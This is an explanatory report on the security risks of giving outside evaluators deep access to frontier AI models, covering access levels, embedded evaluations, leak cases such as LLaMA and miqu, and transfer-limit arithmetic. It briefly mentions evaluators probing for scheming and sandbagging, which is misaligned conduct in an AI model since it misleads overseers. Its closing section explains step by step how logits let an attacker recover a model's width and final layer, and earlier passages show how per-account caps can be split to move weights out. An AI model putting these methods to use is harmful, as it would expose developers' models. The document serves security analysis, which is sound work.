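# Security risks of giving outside parties deep access to AI models

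## What deep access means, who receives it and why they ask for it

A company that develops a large AI model normally lets customers only send it text or images and read what comes back. Deep access is any access beyond that. It can range from seeing the model's unedited reasoning to getting the trained model itself, the records of how it was made and conversations with the staff who made it. Outside parties are people and organisations that the developer does not employ, such as evaluation firms, government institutes, auditors and contractors. Most of them want deep access to find out whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards work. Developers worry that the same access could expose trade secrets or let someone copy or alter the model.

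### The parts of a model

A language model is a very long calculation. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusted. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture (the plan of the calculation) and enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes intermediate values, called activations, and then gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If z<sub>i</sub> is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> divided by the sum of e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup> over all tokens j. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A customer sees the chosen tokens, while an evaluator may ask for the logits or the logarithms of the probabilities (log-probabilities).

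Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the weights. It relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss function, a chosen measure of error. Developers also keep checkpoints (copies of the model from different moments in training) and sometimes a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. They add classifiers, separate programs that screen the finished model's inputs and outputs. Their training records include data, code, recipes, logs and the results of internal tests.

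### From black box to white box

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) sort access by what an auditor can reach. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and studies outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as some activations or the token probabilities. White-box access is unrestricted, so the auditor can inspect weights, activations and gradients and can fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model's history and use, including documents, source code, training data and internal findings.

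The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, which matters a great deal for security. Auditors with this access can run any analysis they like on the model, but only indirectly, and they cannot copy its weights. In the paper's comparison of techniques, it allows every attack, interpretability method and form of fine-tuning that full white-box access does, and copying the weights is the only difference. If that is right, an auditor seldom needs a copy of the model to examine it thoroughly.

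*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the finer scale in current use. Each of its three access levels combines access to the model, information about it and time to work.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries, including to checkpoints and helpful-only versions; raw reasoning text; classifiers on or off | System prompt; broad topics in the training data; safeguards and their measured performance; assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
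| AL2 (grey-box) | AL1, plus log-probabilities, classifier responses, control of how tokens are picked, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | AL1, plus tool configurations, run-time settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | AL2, plus full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function; the classifiers themselves | AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds and staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

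At AL1, a team testing for biological risk might ask for the helpful-only version of the model with the classifiers switched off, because a refusal can hide real ability. At AL2, the team could ask to fine-tune the model on the team's own examples to see whether a suppressed skill comes back. At AL3, it could ask for the model's activations during a test, to look for internal signs of deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging.

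The labels are not yet safe to use as shorthand in a contract, because papers define them differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence institute RUSI with support from Google, borrows the three levels but places raw reasoning text at AL2, where Charnock and colleagues have it at AL1. It also includes the weights in AL3, which Charnock and colleagues do not list there. The classification of fine-tuning also varies, and Casper and colleagues treat it as a white-box technique. Two parties who agree on "AL2 access" should therefore list what it includes.

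### Who receives access

Specialist evaluators ask for the most access. METR, a nonprofit, measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Irregular tests hacking ability, and SecureBio tests knowledge of biology. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR also had outside-the-box access when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in October 2025, drawing on unredacted internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

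Governments have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation works through voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both bodies several versions of their classifiers and explained how the safeguards work and where they were known to fail.

Since September 2026, some evaluators have worked inside AI companies. Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture and admitted a METR team in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, as described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo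 Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review the company's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models in training.

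In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire, an outside firm that studies model internals during training runs, now comes close to doing so, although its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Other outsiders see sensitive material without auditing anything. Data contractors help to write, collect or grade the examples for fine-tuning, so they learn part of the training recipe. Hurel and colleagues mention one such firm, working for Anthropic, that left open a folder with guidance on which websites to use. Security measures that cover only evaluators would not prevent a leak like this. Customers who get a model before its release are also in this group, though most of them see only its outputs.

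### Why black-box tests fall short

Casper and colleagues make four main criticisms of audits that rely only on queries. First, there are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors guess which ones matter and miss jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). Second, queries do not show which part of a system is responsible for a result. If a dangerous question gets no answer, the auditor cannot tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. Third, the choice of questions biases the result, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Fourth, explanations based only on outputs are often wrong about why the model did what it did.

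Even a little more access can greatly reduce the number of times an auditor has to run a model. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who can only sample needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is roughly 0.05. An auditor who can get log-probabilities for a text of their choosing needs only one pass through the model. The log-probabilities of the answer's tokens add up to the logarithm of its probability, which here is about −9.2, and e<sup>−9.2</sup> is roughly 1 in 10,000. This method covers only that wording, however, and a model may express the same dangerous advice in thousands of ways.

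Gradients show which small change to an input would push the model nearer to a failure, so auditors can work towards a harmful prompt step by step instead of guessing, as a black-box tester has to. With access to activations, auditors can alter the model's internal state directly or look for information that is encoded in the model but doesn't appear in its answers. Fine-tuning brings out dormant abilities, which is important when customers will also be able to fine-tune the model. Records and staff interviews let auditors trace a fault to a dataset or a decision, and focus their tests on areas the company has not examined.

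The best-known objection came from Google, which told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is somewhat persuasive for source code, which reveals little about what a network learned in training, but not for gradients or activations, which come from the trained network itself.

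A more serious problem is that the experiments in which white-box methods exposed what queries had missed come mostly from openly published models, because researchers had access to their internals. The people who make the argument for deeper access also have a stake in it. Several people who wrote the 2024 paper worked at Apollo Research, and Stephen Casper co-wrote both that paper and the Charnock paper. Deeper access also doesn't fix the weakness of the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to conclude much from results beyond the settings of the test. The technical case for deeper access is still sound, since an auditor with white-box tools can do everything a black-box tester can and more, but it is much less certain how many additional dangers such access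 would uncover in the leading closed models.

Confidentiality and the need for expertise are reasons to give deep access to a few people rather than the public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, much as a company's accounts do. Anthropic likewise wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators see it and publish their conclusions. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments protect against blind spots.

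### Rules and pledges

The most detailed rules are European. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits the developers that sign it to give independent evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. It calls for "appropriate" access and leaves the word open, but some of its provisions are concrete. As Charnock and colleagues read them, signatories must provide:

- for monitoring after release, the model versions with the fewest safety measures, together with their reasoning text
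- where the risk and the method call for it, training data, test sets and past results
- at least 20 business days for most evaluations

They match their three levels to the Code's standards of "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, which would make AL1 the minimum. This is their interpretation, and they say the Code allows others.

In practice, evaluators have had far less time than the 20 days. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and received four. The Code also binds only its signatories. According to NPR, no law required developers to submit to third-party evaluation at the end of September 2026. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, but only from 2028.

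In 2026 developers made a series of promises about outside evaluation. In September Anthropic committed to giving evaluators access like an employee's, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord whose terms include work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and does not specify how deep the access must be.

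As of late November, METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI offers its assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code and training data, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) held that this falls short of Altman's pledge. The commentator thezvi agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, citing short engagements, no access to the company's internal chat and limits on whom assessors may interview. Judging by the published terms, the critics are right that OpenAI fell short of the pledge, though it may well have met the looser accord.

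### Five threats to keep apart

If a developer gives a small evaluation firm a month of AL2 access through an interface on the developer's own servers, five things could go wrong.

Leakage means that proprietary information reaches someone who has no right to it, whether or not anyone intended it. An analyst at the firm might describe the developer's training methods to a friend at a rival, or lose a laptop containing notes on them. An evaluator who works for several developers can carry know-how from one to the next without noticing.

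Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights. In this arrangement the firm never holds the weights, so a thief would have to break into the servers or get help from an insider. A successful thief has the whole model and can remove its safeguards and run it outside the developer's control.

Someone with a login from the firm can reverse engineer a model without breaking in. They send many queries and use the log-probabilities that come back to calculate hidden facts, such as the model's internal dimensions. In distillation, a related method, a rival trains its own model on the outputs until it has similar abilities. Hurel and colleagues class distillation as model theft, but the rival does not take the original weights, so securing them does not prevent it.

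Tampering means changing the model, its safeguards or its data so that the model behaves in ways the developer did not intend. The firm's permission to fine-tune is the obvious route to tampering, if its altered copy could ever reach other users. A jailbreak differs from tampering because it manipulates the model's behavior for one session and leaves the weights unchanged.

A member of the firm can misuse the model by asking the helpful-only version for help with a cyberattack, without taking anything from the developer or changing anything.

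One incident can combine several of these. A criminal who steals the evaluator's password might use the model for an attack, query it to work out its hidden dimensions and read the confidential documents.

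## Tracing how proprietary information could leak

An evaluator who reads a model's raw reasoning, interviews its engineers and receives its internal test reports learns many things the developer has never published. Some of this information would do lasting harm if the wrong people obtained it, while some will be out of date within weeks. It also varies widely in size, so a safeguard that prevents the theft of a two-terabyte file may not prevent the leak of a fact that fits in one sentence.

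### What a developer could lose

According to Hurel and colleagues, exposing a model's architecture, training data, weights or the infrastructure that runs it could undo a large investment in research. An outside party may also see test results, known weaknesses, parts of the security design and release plans. The lifetimes in this table are rough estimates.

| Asset | Who would want it | How long it stays valuable | Can the developer undo a leak? |
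|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Rivals, governments, criminals who want a model without safeguards | Until equally good models are freely available, perhaps one to three years | No |
| Algorithmic secrets | Rival developers, governments with their own AI programmes | Until others discover or publish the same idea, from months to several years | No |
| Training data | Rivals, data sellers, copyright holders | Years, since later models can reuse it; personal data can stay sensitive for a lifetime | No |
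| Internal test results | Rivals, journalists, investors | Mostly until release, when anyone can test the model | No, but most of the harm passes quickly |
| Known weaknesses | Criminals, hostile states, people who want forbidden answers | Until the developer fixes them | Largely, by fixing them |
| Security design | Anyone planning to steal the weights | Until the developer rebuilds its systems | Partly: new keys take hours, a new network takes months |
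| Release plans | Rivals, journalists, stock traders | Until the announcement | Partly, by changing the plans |

Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still needs hardware to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) at 2 bytes each fills the memory of about 25 AI chips with 80 GB apiece, or seven chips if the thief compresses it to 4 bits per parameter. Most hobbyists couldn't get that much hardware, but a company, a government or a criminal group that can rent chips could. The files also reveal the size of every layer, which is part of the architecture, but they don't directly reveal the training recipe or the data.

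Algorithmic secrets appeal to a smaller group, because only an organisation with its own engineers and a lot of computing power can use them. To such a rival, they may be worth more than the weights, because a better training method improves every model it trains afterwards, while stolen weights give it only one model that becomes outdated.

Leaked training data can harm people unconnected to the developer. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, warns in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that an evaluation may expose personal data about the people in a dataset. Some people also have a legitimate interest in seeing the data. Commenters told the agency that creators should be able to request access to datasets to look for their own copyrighted works. A developer may therefore fear a lawsuit over leaked training data as much as competition.

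Most test results stop being sensitive once the model is released, but test questions remain sensitive. If the questions reach the public internet, later models may train on them. A high score then no longer shows that a model has the ability being tested, and the developer or evaluator has to write a new test. Detailed results from hacking or biology tests can also show criminals which tasks the model is good enough to help with.

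Of the assets that could leak, only knowledge of a model's weaknesses can be made worthless afterwards, because the developer can fix them. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who fine-tune a model and examine its safety classifiers learn ways around the safeguards, and that this knowledge would help attackers. The developer can start on a repair only once it hears of the leak, and a three-month delay gives attackers three months to use the weakness. It therefore matters a lot that outside parties report their own mistakes quickly.

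The security design includes details such as the network layout and the list of accounts that can access the weights. It has little value in itself, but a thief could use it to work out where to start. Even very small details can reveal release plans. Hurel and colleagues include the model's name among the data that an evaluator may see even with black-box access, and the name of an unannounced model reveals that it exists.

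NTIA notes that outside access can endanger a company's trade secrets and its controls against misuse. A leaked launch date harms the developer and almost nobody else, while leaked weights or a working method of bypassing a biology filter could harm the public. When a developer refuses access on security grounds, the public therefore has good reason to support the refusal if it protects the weights, but much less if it protects an embarrassing test result.

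### How the information gets out

**Copied files.** An analyst might save a document to a laptop, forward it to a private email address or let a cloud service back it up. Most people make such copies for innocent reasons, such as working on a train, which makes the few malicious copies hard to spot. Files can also leak without a theft, as when Anthropic's data contractor left a folder open. A criminal who has stolen an analyst's password can copy files too. Copying leaves traces, and Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who opened which files. Investigators can use these records to identify who copied a file, but not to get the copy back.

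**Stored transcripts.** Evaluators keep records of their tests so they can check surprising results and defend their conclusions. These records may contain the prompts, the model's raw reasoning, its tool use and sometimes the developer's system prompt. If the test used a helpful-only version of the model, they may also include dangerous instructions in full. If the records leaked, a rival could train its own model on the reasoning, and a criminal could copy a prompt that defeated the safeguards.

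Evaluators tend to keep these records after the project ends. An evaluator whose login expired in March may still have every transcript on its own servers in December. Hurel and colleagues include accidental exposure and persistent access among their seven categories of risk. Information can also leak through automated grading, a less obvious route. Evaluators often use one language model to score the answers of another. If the grader belongs to a different developer and runs on that developer's servers, the evaluator has sent one company's confidential transcripts to its competitor.

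Published reports are meant to inform the public, but their details can expose sensitive information. A description of how testers got past a filter can serve as instructions. A chart of scores for successive checkpoints shows how quickly training improved the model, and the dates of testing hint at the launch date. Two reports on the same model may each look harmless but reveal something sensitive when combined, which is hard for a developer to notice if it reviews them separately. Redaction can remove details before publication, but it achieves little afterwards because readers and web archives already have copies.

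People can leak proprietary information in conversation, either by talking about their work over dinner and at conferences or by asking questions. Suppose an evaluator learns at one company that a certain kind of synthetic data greatly improved its model. A month later, the evaluator asks a second company whether it has tried that kind of data. This is a sensible question to ask in an assessment, but by asking it the evaluator has shown the second company where to look. Neither company's logs contain anything unusual, because no file was transferred.

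**Tacit knowledge** is know-how that people carry in their heads and often couldn't write down completely. It includes a sense of which methods are promising, which warning signs matter in a training run and which ideas failed. Knowing what failed can be the most useful part. If a developer has tried 20 mixtures of training data and only one helped, a person who remembers which one can spare a rival the other 19 experiments. Even an honest evaluator who works for several developers may be unable to keep such knowledge separate, because people can't deliberately forget what they have learned. Tacit knowledge also spreads when people change jobs, though much of what they take with them is professional experience they are free to use.

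### Why transfer limits protect weights but not secrets

One common safeguard is a limit on how much data can leave a secure system. Suppose a developer caps the traffic out of the outside party's workspace at 1 GB a day. A model with N parameters at b bits each occupies N × b / 8 bytes, so the time a thief needs is

days = (N × b / 8) ÷ daily cap in bytes.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 2 TB. At 1 GB a day, a thief would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to copy it out. The thief can first round each parameter to 4 bits, a form of compression called quantisation that somewhat lowers the model's quality. This reduces the file to 500 GB and the time to 500 days.

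| What leaves | Size | Time or share of a 1 GB daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2 TB | 2,000 days |
| 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 500 GB | 500 days |
| 70 billion parameters at 4 bits | 35 GB | 35 days |
| 2,000 pages of plain text | about 6 MB | 0.6% of one day |
| A written account of the training recipe | 50 KB | 0.005% of one day |

The cap protects a very large model even better than the number of days suggests. After 200 days, the thief has a tenth of the 2 TB file and can't run the model with it. Casper and colleagues consider a small subset of the weights unlikely to pose a significant security risk. The security team has years to notice a steady transfer at the maximum rate, and the model will probably be obsolete by the time the transfer finishes.

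However, the cap is much easier to defeat than the table suggests if the developer sets it per account. Twenty accounts with 1 GB a day each could move the compressed trillion-parameter model out in 25 days. The cap has to cover the whole system and every way out of it, including disks that a technician could carry out. It also protects small models less. At 1 GB a day, someone could copy a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits in five weeks, which is within the length of some current evaluations.

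The cap does almost nothing to protect secrets. A 50 KB text file holds about 8,000 words, enough to describe an architecture, a data mixture and the main settings of a training run. A thief could send 20,000 copies of that file in a day before reaching the cap. Even 2,000 pages of documents come to only about 6 MB, at 3,000 characters a page. If diagrams made the files a hundred times larger, they would still fit within one day's cap.

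A stricter cap would not solve this. To block the 50 KB file, the developer would have to limit traffic to less than 50 KB a day, and then the evaluator could take away hardly any results. Ten thousand test transcripts of 100 KB each come to 1 GB. Raw activations take up even more space. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer produces a million values for every token, or 2 MB at 2 bytes each, so the original 1 GB cap would let out the activations for only 500 tokens a day. Evaluators who study activations in any quantity would have to do so on the developer's servers. No cap would stop an analyst who has memorised the one important idea in the training recipe from passing it on.

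Developers should therefore use transfer limits to protect weights, but not rely on them to protect algorithmic secrets. Protecting those secrets depends on who sees them and how much each person sees. The calculation also assumes that the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and that they would leave as files. Reverse engineering a model from its outputs, however, can need far less traffic.

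### Two leaks of weights that developers had shared

Meta released LLaMA, a set of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to selected researchers in February 2023. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta approved applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories case by case, under a licence for noncommercial research. Approved researchers received the model weights, as CyberScoop reported, so an unknown number of outside computers soon held complete copies.

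In early March someone posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy for the owner to delete. According to CyberScoop, a user asked Meta, on its page on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add the torrent link there.

An approved researcher may have leaked Meta's models, as people often say, but the public evidence doesn't settle it. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier, meant to help trace leaks, in the files. Meta said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". The programmer shawwn, whom The Verge interviewed about the leak, said he had downloaded the models from Facebook itself, not 4chan. More than one route may have been open, and securing a download system would take different measures from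 stopping a dishonest researcher.

Meta could not take the model back after the leak. It sent copyright complaints, and at least one GitHub repository went offline, but the torrent still worked and 4chan users claimed to be running the model on their own machines. Meta did not deny the leak, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company said it would continue sharing models with researchers. Three months later, two US senators, Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the model's possible use in fraud, malware and harassment. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, states that Meta's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal".

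The second leak has a clearer origin. In early 2024 a model called miqu appeared on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and on the same day an anonymous user posted a link to the files on 4chan, according to The Decoder. Some users suspected that Mistral, a French developer, had leaked the model as publicity. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a post on X quoted by VentureBeat. The leaked files were a quantised copy of an old model and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps an owner recognise a copy.

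Mistral made Miqu, a quick adaptation of Meta's published Llama 2 model, so that it could start working with a few selected customers. Even so, Miqu equalled or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most early tests by users, and only GPT-4 did better on one benchmark, as The Decoder reported. A developer that shares a model because it is old may therefore be giving away more than it realizes.

Mistral's response was relaxed. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the page that hosted the files, users joked with Mensch and urged him to release the full-precision version too. One user guessed that the uploader had only the compressed files. If so, compression reduced Mistral's loss, but the leaked model was still attractive.

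In both cases the developer had already let the weights leave its servers. The LLaMA leak is the closer parallel to an audit, since Meta said it shared the models partly so that researchers could help evaluate them. The miqu leak involved a customer, which may have less to lose than an evaluation firm that depends on developers' trust. Neither leak seems to have seriously damaged the company, but LLaMA was a research model that Meta was already handing out widely, and Mensch described miqu as something Mistral had "distributed quite openly". Leaked weights from a leading closed model with advanced hacking skills could do much more harm, and the developer would be no more able to recall them.

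Identifying marks can discourage leaks by people who know about them, and they may help a developer decide whom to sue or stop supplying, but they can't disable a leaked copy. De facto white-box access avoids the problem both companies had, because the outside party never has a copy to leak.

### Whether auditors leak more than employees

Developers already trust many employees with their secrets. Casper and colleagues argue that confidentiality rules and legal enforcement could reduce the risk from auditors to a level comparable with the risk from employees. They also suggest, without offering data, that employees may pose the greater risk of sharing tacit knowledge with competitors, because developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

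The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, shows what an insider can do. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered how to build the infrastructure for training large models, including Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a special network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights.

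During the same period, by about June 2022, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, citing the indictment, quotes a Zhisuan document from that November that referred to Google's computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was promoting the company in China, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he were at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

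In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but he upheld the trade-secret convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

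On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He also ordered two years of supervised release, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding has appealed. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network in October.

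It is not clear that a rival ever profited. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In August the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Both descriptions may be fair, because even a feeble plan was enough to get the files out of one of the world's largest technology companies over roughly a year.

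More than four years passed between the first uploads and the sentence, and many algorithmic secrets would be worthless by then. A prosecution can punish a thief and may deter the next one, but it can't undo the leak while the information is still valuable.

In an older case from the chip industry, Peter Kisang Kim took trade secrets from Broadcom shortly before he left, then consulted them while working for a start-up based in China. Prosecutors could not clearly show this last step with Ding. Kim received eight months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

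Both men fit the motive that Casper and colleagues describe, since each stole from an employer while he had a new business or job waiting. But both took documents, so neither case shows how much tacit knowledge employees take with them. Other court cases are unlikely to show this either, because a researcher who uses what they learned to make better decisions at a rival leaves no file for a prosecutor to find and may have broken no law.

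Without data, the claim that employees are a greater leak risk than outside auditors rests on what each group knows and how many people are in it. An engineer who spends three years on training runs knows far more about them than an auditor who reads a summary and interviews a few people. Employees also far outnumber auditors. If 1,000 employees know important secrets and each has a 1% chance per year of passing one to a rival, ten leaks a year are expected. Six embedded evaluators who are each twice as likely to leak would add 0.12. The percentages are invented, but with a difference in headcount like this, auditors would have to be far more likely to leak than employees to account for most leaks.

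An engineer normally works for one developer at a time, but an auditor may work with several. Someone at METR, which has worked with four competing developers, could connect facts that no employee of any one of them knows. Recruitment is a risk with evaluators as well as employees, because evaluators have skills that developers want, and an evaluator who takes a job with one developer may bring knowledge of several others.

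It is also unclear whether employees or outside evaluators have the stronger reason to keep information secret. An employee who leaks may lose a well-paid job and shares in the company. An evaluation firm could lose the access that all its work depends on. That is a powerful incentive for the firm but a weaker one for an analyst who is about to leave it. Casper and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether developers could get outsiders to follow protective rules as reliably as employees do if no legal structure backs up those rules.

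The claim is probably right about employees as a group but unproven about individuals. It also compares auditors with employees, whereas a developer needs its employees in any case, so any risk from auditors is additional. For a handful of evaluators with limited access, that additional risk is likely to be small compared with what the developer already accepts. It would not be small if hundreds of contractors received the same documents.

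No case of an evaluator deliberately leaking an AI developer's secrets is widely known. Charnock and colleagues call leaks by third parties unlikely, although they also argue from general considerations and not from a count of incidents. The clean record is encouraging but short. If 100 evaluators had each had a year of deep access without a leak, a true rate of 3% a year would still be consistent with that record, by the "rule of three" (with no events in n trials, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n). Companies may also settle leaks privately, and people would seldom notice an accidental remark or a remembered idea. The closest documented example is still miqu, a set of model weights that a customer's employee deliberately leaked.

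## Judging what can be reverse engineered from each kind of access

The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu started with complete files, which an evaluator who works through an interface on the developer's servers doesn't have. But the model calculates every output from its weights, so someone who collects enough outputs can sometimes work backwards to the weights. With logits, they can recover most of the information about the model's last layer. Activations and gradients could expose many more layers. Plain text reveals no weights, but a rival can use it to train another model with similar abilities.

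### What logits reveal

By its last step, a language model has turned the text so far into a list of d numbers, called the hidden vector h. It multiplies this vector by a matrix W, a table of weights, to get the logits z:

z = W × h

W has one row for every token in the vocabulary and d columns, where d is the model's width. The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. The first LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this difference in size to find d and then W.

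Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and d = 2. An attacker sends it three prompts and records the logits, but can't see the rows of W or the three hidden vectors, which are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 5).

| Token | Row of W (hidden) | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
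| D | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | −5 |
| E | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | −5 |

Token D's first logit, for instance, is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. The logits for prompt 3 are exactly twice those for prompt 2 minus those for prompt 1, and any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two lists. Five logits could in principle vary in five independent ways, but only two of these lists are independent. The stacked lists therefore have rank 2, and the attacker learns that d is 2.

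The lists for prompts 1 and 2, placed side by side, also give the attacker W × G, where G is the 2-by-2 matrix whose columns are the first two hidden vectors. The attacker doesn't know G, and collecting more logits won't reveal it, because W × G with the hidden vector G<sup>−1</sup> × h gives the same logits as W with h. The attacker can therefore recover W only up to an invertible d-by-d transformation, which is an unknown but reversible mixing of its columns.

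Real models round their numbers, so no list is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker instead calculates singular values, which measure how much the logits vary in each independent direction, and looks for the point where they drop sharply to almost nothing. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, but the method gave 757, and the model turned out to use, in effect, only 757 of its dimensions.

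In early 2024 no commercial interface that the team knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The team used a large bias B to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token R. If y stands for the log-probabilities that came back, then for each of the four tokens

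z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>R</sub> = y<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>R</sub> − B.

Repeating this with other tokens gives every logit relative to R, which is enough to run the attack. The team tried the attack on five of OpenAI's models with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
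| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish two of them. For ada and babbage, the recovered matrix had a typical error of 0.0007 or less per weight after the team corrected for the unknown mixing. By comparison, random weights gave an error of about 0.02 on the open models where the team tested them. The team didn't recover the matrix for the other three models, to keep those weights secure, and it deleted the data from the attack.

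### Why deep access brings the old attack back

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the team warned them. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) notes that major models no longer accept the queries the attack relied on. Ordinary customers therefore can no longer carry out the attack in its original form.

An evaluator with AL3 access doesn't need those queries, because AL3 includes full logits. Carlini and colleagues treated such an interface as a teaching example that no company would offer. If the interface returns the logits at every position in a text, a single document of about 10,000 tokens (7,500 words) could be enough to find the width and last layer of a model with d = 10,000. Full log-probabilities work equally well, because they differ from the logits only by a constant at each position, which the attacker can cancel by subtracting one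 token's value from the rest.

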